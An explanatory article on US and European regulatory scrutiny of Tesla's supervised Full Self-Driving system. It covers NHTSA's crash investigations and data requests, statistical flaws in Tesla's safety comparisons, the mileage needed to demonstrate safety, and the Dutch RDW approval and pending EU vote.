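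NHTSA began examining Tesla's FSD system on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes as a sign that the problem may be real and significant. One of the nine crashes killed a person and another injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more such crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

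Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

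These crashes show that the detector can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often it does. NHTSA picked them because they happened in poor visibility. To compute a miss rate, the investigators would also need to know how often the detector warned the driver in time, and how often it missed poor visibility but no crash followed.

### The numbers NHTSA asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests. Several require Tesla to supply, for two versions of the detector, the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses, the alarm threshold, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also asked which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognize.

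Tesla also has to state how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view and alert the driver, and how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. The two answers have to be considered together because the car keeps moving during the delay. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the detector takes 2 seconds to recognize fog, and the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to react. The car covers 105 metres before anyone brakes. If an obstacle was 100 metres ahead when the fog began, the car hits it at full speed even though the detector worked.

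Two further requests concern false alarms. NHTSA asked what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this increased misses. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook real warnings.

The investigators also want the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which they consider particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do.

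Most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the data on individual crashes. The public may never see the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or were requests for redaction.

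The second investigation covers mistakes that can happen without fog, such as running red lights and crossing into oncoming lanes. Of the 80 incidents that Electrek (2026) counted by December 2025, 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and 4 from the media. The total therefore depends on how many drivers complain, and the agency may never hear about a violation that the driver corrects in time.

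### Crash rates and what they compare

The best-known crash rates for FSD come from Tesla. Its executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. These claims are inconsistent, since 85% fewer crashes would make the car between six and seven times safer.

NHTSA cannot check them with the crash reports it collects from carmakers, because it does not require carmakers to report how far their cars drive. In its July letter, it asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated into FSD, simpler assistance systems and manual driving. With those figures, the agency could at least calculate a crash rate itself.

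In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out several objections to Tesla's figures in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing largely on reporting by Reuters:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a national count of crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, which includes many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks modern safety features.
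- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was active within 5 seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that cars transmit automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

The senators are not neutral, because they want stricter rules, but the first objection is easy to test with arithmetic. Suppose airbags deploy in 40 of every 100 tow-away crashes. A system exactly as safe as the average driver would then have 40 airbag crashes for every 100 tow-away crashes in the comparison group, and comparing those two counts would make it look 2.5 times safer.

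Road type can distort a comparison just as much. If cars crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million in cities, a fleet that drives 90% of its miles on highways has 1.3 crashes per million miles, and one that splits its miles equally has 2.5. The first fleet looks almost twice as safe without being safer on either kind of road. This error multiplies with the airbag error, and together they would make an average system look nearly five times safer. These figures are invented and do not estimate the error in Tesla's claims.

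Even with better definitions, a crash rate for supervised cars reflects both the system and its drivers, so it can't predict how often the cars would crash without a driver. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers correct 99 out of 100, so the cars crash once per million miles. If months of smooth driving make the drivers less attentive and they correct only 95, crashes become five times as frequent although the software is the same.

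Drivers also influence which miles and crashes count towards FSD's record. If a driver switches FSD off when fog appears, the most difficult miles count as manual driving. If a driver takes control 6 seconds before a crash, the crash also counts as manual under Tesla's 5-second rule.

It can be hard to establish whether the driver or the software was in control, even for a single crash. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

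### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose all these comparison problems were solved. How far would the cars have to drive? RAND, a research institute, answered this for fatal crashes in 2016. American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Applying the zero-failure bound to miles instead of test runs gives the distance n that a fleet must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

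n = ln(20) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that it is 20% lower takes more than 10 billion miles by a standard calculation, because the two rates are so close. For a less severe type of crash that happens once per million miles with human drivers, 3 million crash-free miles are enough to show that the fleet's rate is no higher, but that is little evidence about deaths unless the two kinds of crash rise and fall together.

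In a post that NHTSA quotes in its July letter, Tesla said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 32 hours. But that figure includes miles driven without FSD, and a driver supervises the car even when FSD is engaged.

Cars that drive without supervision would give more direct evidence, but there are few of them. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the Tesla robotaxis covered by the petition at about 1,000. If each drove 200 miles a day, they would need almost four years to cover 275 million miles, and the software would have to stay the same for all of that time. If Tesla replaced the software every two months, each car would have to average about 190 miles per hour, 24 hours a day, to cover that distance before the next version. In practice, an analyst has to pool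 several versions and assume that none of the updates made the cars more dangerous.

### What European regulators accept

European authorities approve a system before customers can use it, so they cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of tests on tracks and public roads. The Next Web (2026) lists what Tesla provided:

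- data from 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads
- 4,500 closed-track tests
- 13,000 ride-along evaluations
- proof that it met more than 400 separate requirements

RDW also carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own. None of this requires equations for the car's motion or a model of its cameras.

RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it compared test cars using FSD in Europe with the most recent Tesla models driven without it. This is better than a comparison with the average American car, because the cars in both groups are similar in age, brakes and airbags. But it does not remove the effect of the driver, who may be more alert in a test car than a customer would be after a year of commuting.

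The distance, which EVWire gives as 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles), also limits what the data can show. Even if nobody died in that distance, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 250 times the American average. The data can reveal problems that occur every few thousand kilometres, such as drifting out of the lane or braking for no reason. Track tests can add rare situations, but only those that testers think to stage.

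RDW's approval therefore depends heavily on the driver. RDW states that a car with FSD "is not self-driving" and that the driver must always remain in control. It also says that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent safety group, singles out this claim in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). However, the nine American crashes suggest that drivers may not know when the cameras' view has become poor.

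Since 2022, the EU has had separate rules for cars without a supervising driver, set out in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The maker has to document why its system is safe, much as in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Authorities assess this argument, audit how the company manages safety, and require physical tests and reports from cars in service. A maker that relies on simulation also has to show that its simulator is credible. The argument can rest on test statistics where there is no mathematical model.

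RDW also continues to monitor FSD on the road, and has approved a change to the software since the original approval. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026, RDW approved a reduction in how far the system can exceed speed limits, from 50% to 10%. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the highest permitted speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. Crash data from before the change come from cars that could drive faster than the current version, so they may make it look worse than it is.

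Outsiders can't check the comparison behind the approval, because European regulators keep the data confidential. Norway's road agency, which has seen at least some of the data, has told drivers that it makes the cars look less safe than Tesla's public statistics do, according to emails seen by Reuters.

The Dutch approval is provisional and needs an exemption, since EU rules allow hands-free systems of this kind only on highways. ETSC says FSD also appears to go beyond the next planned amendments to UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems. About a dozen member states have recognized the Dutch approval. Approval for the whole EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December 2026 as a possible date for the vote. A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals, according to ecomento's *EU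 verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).
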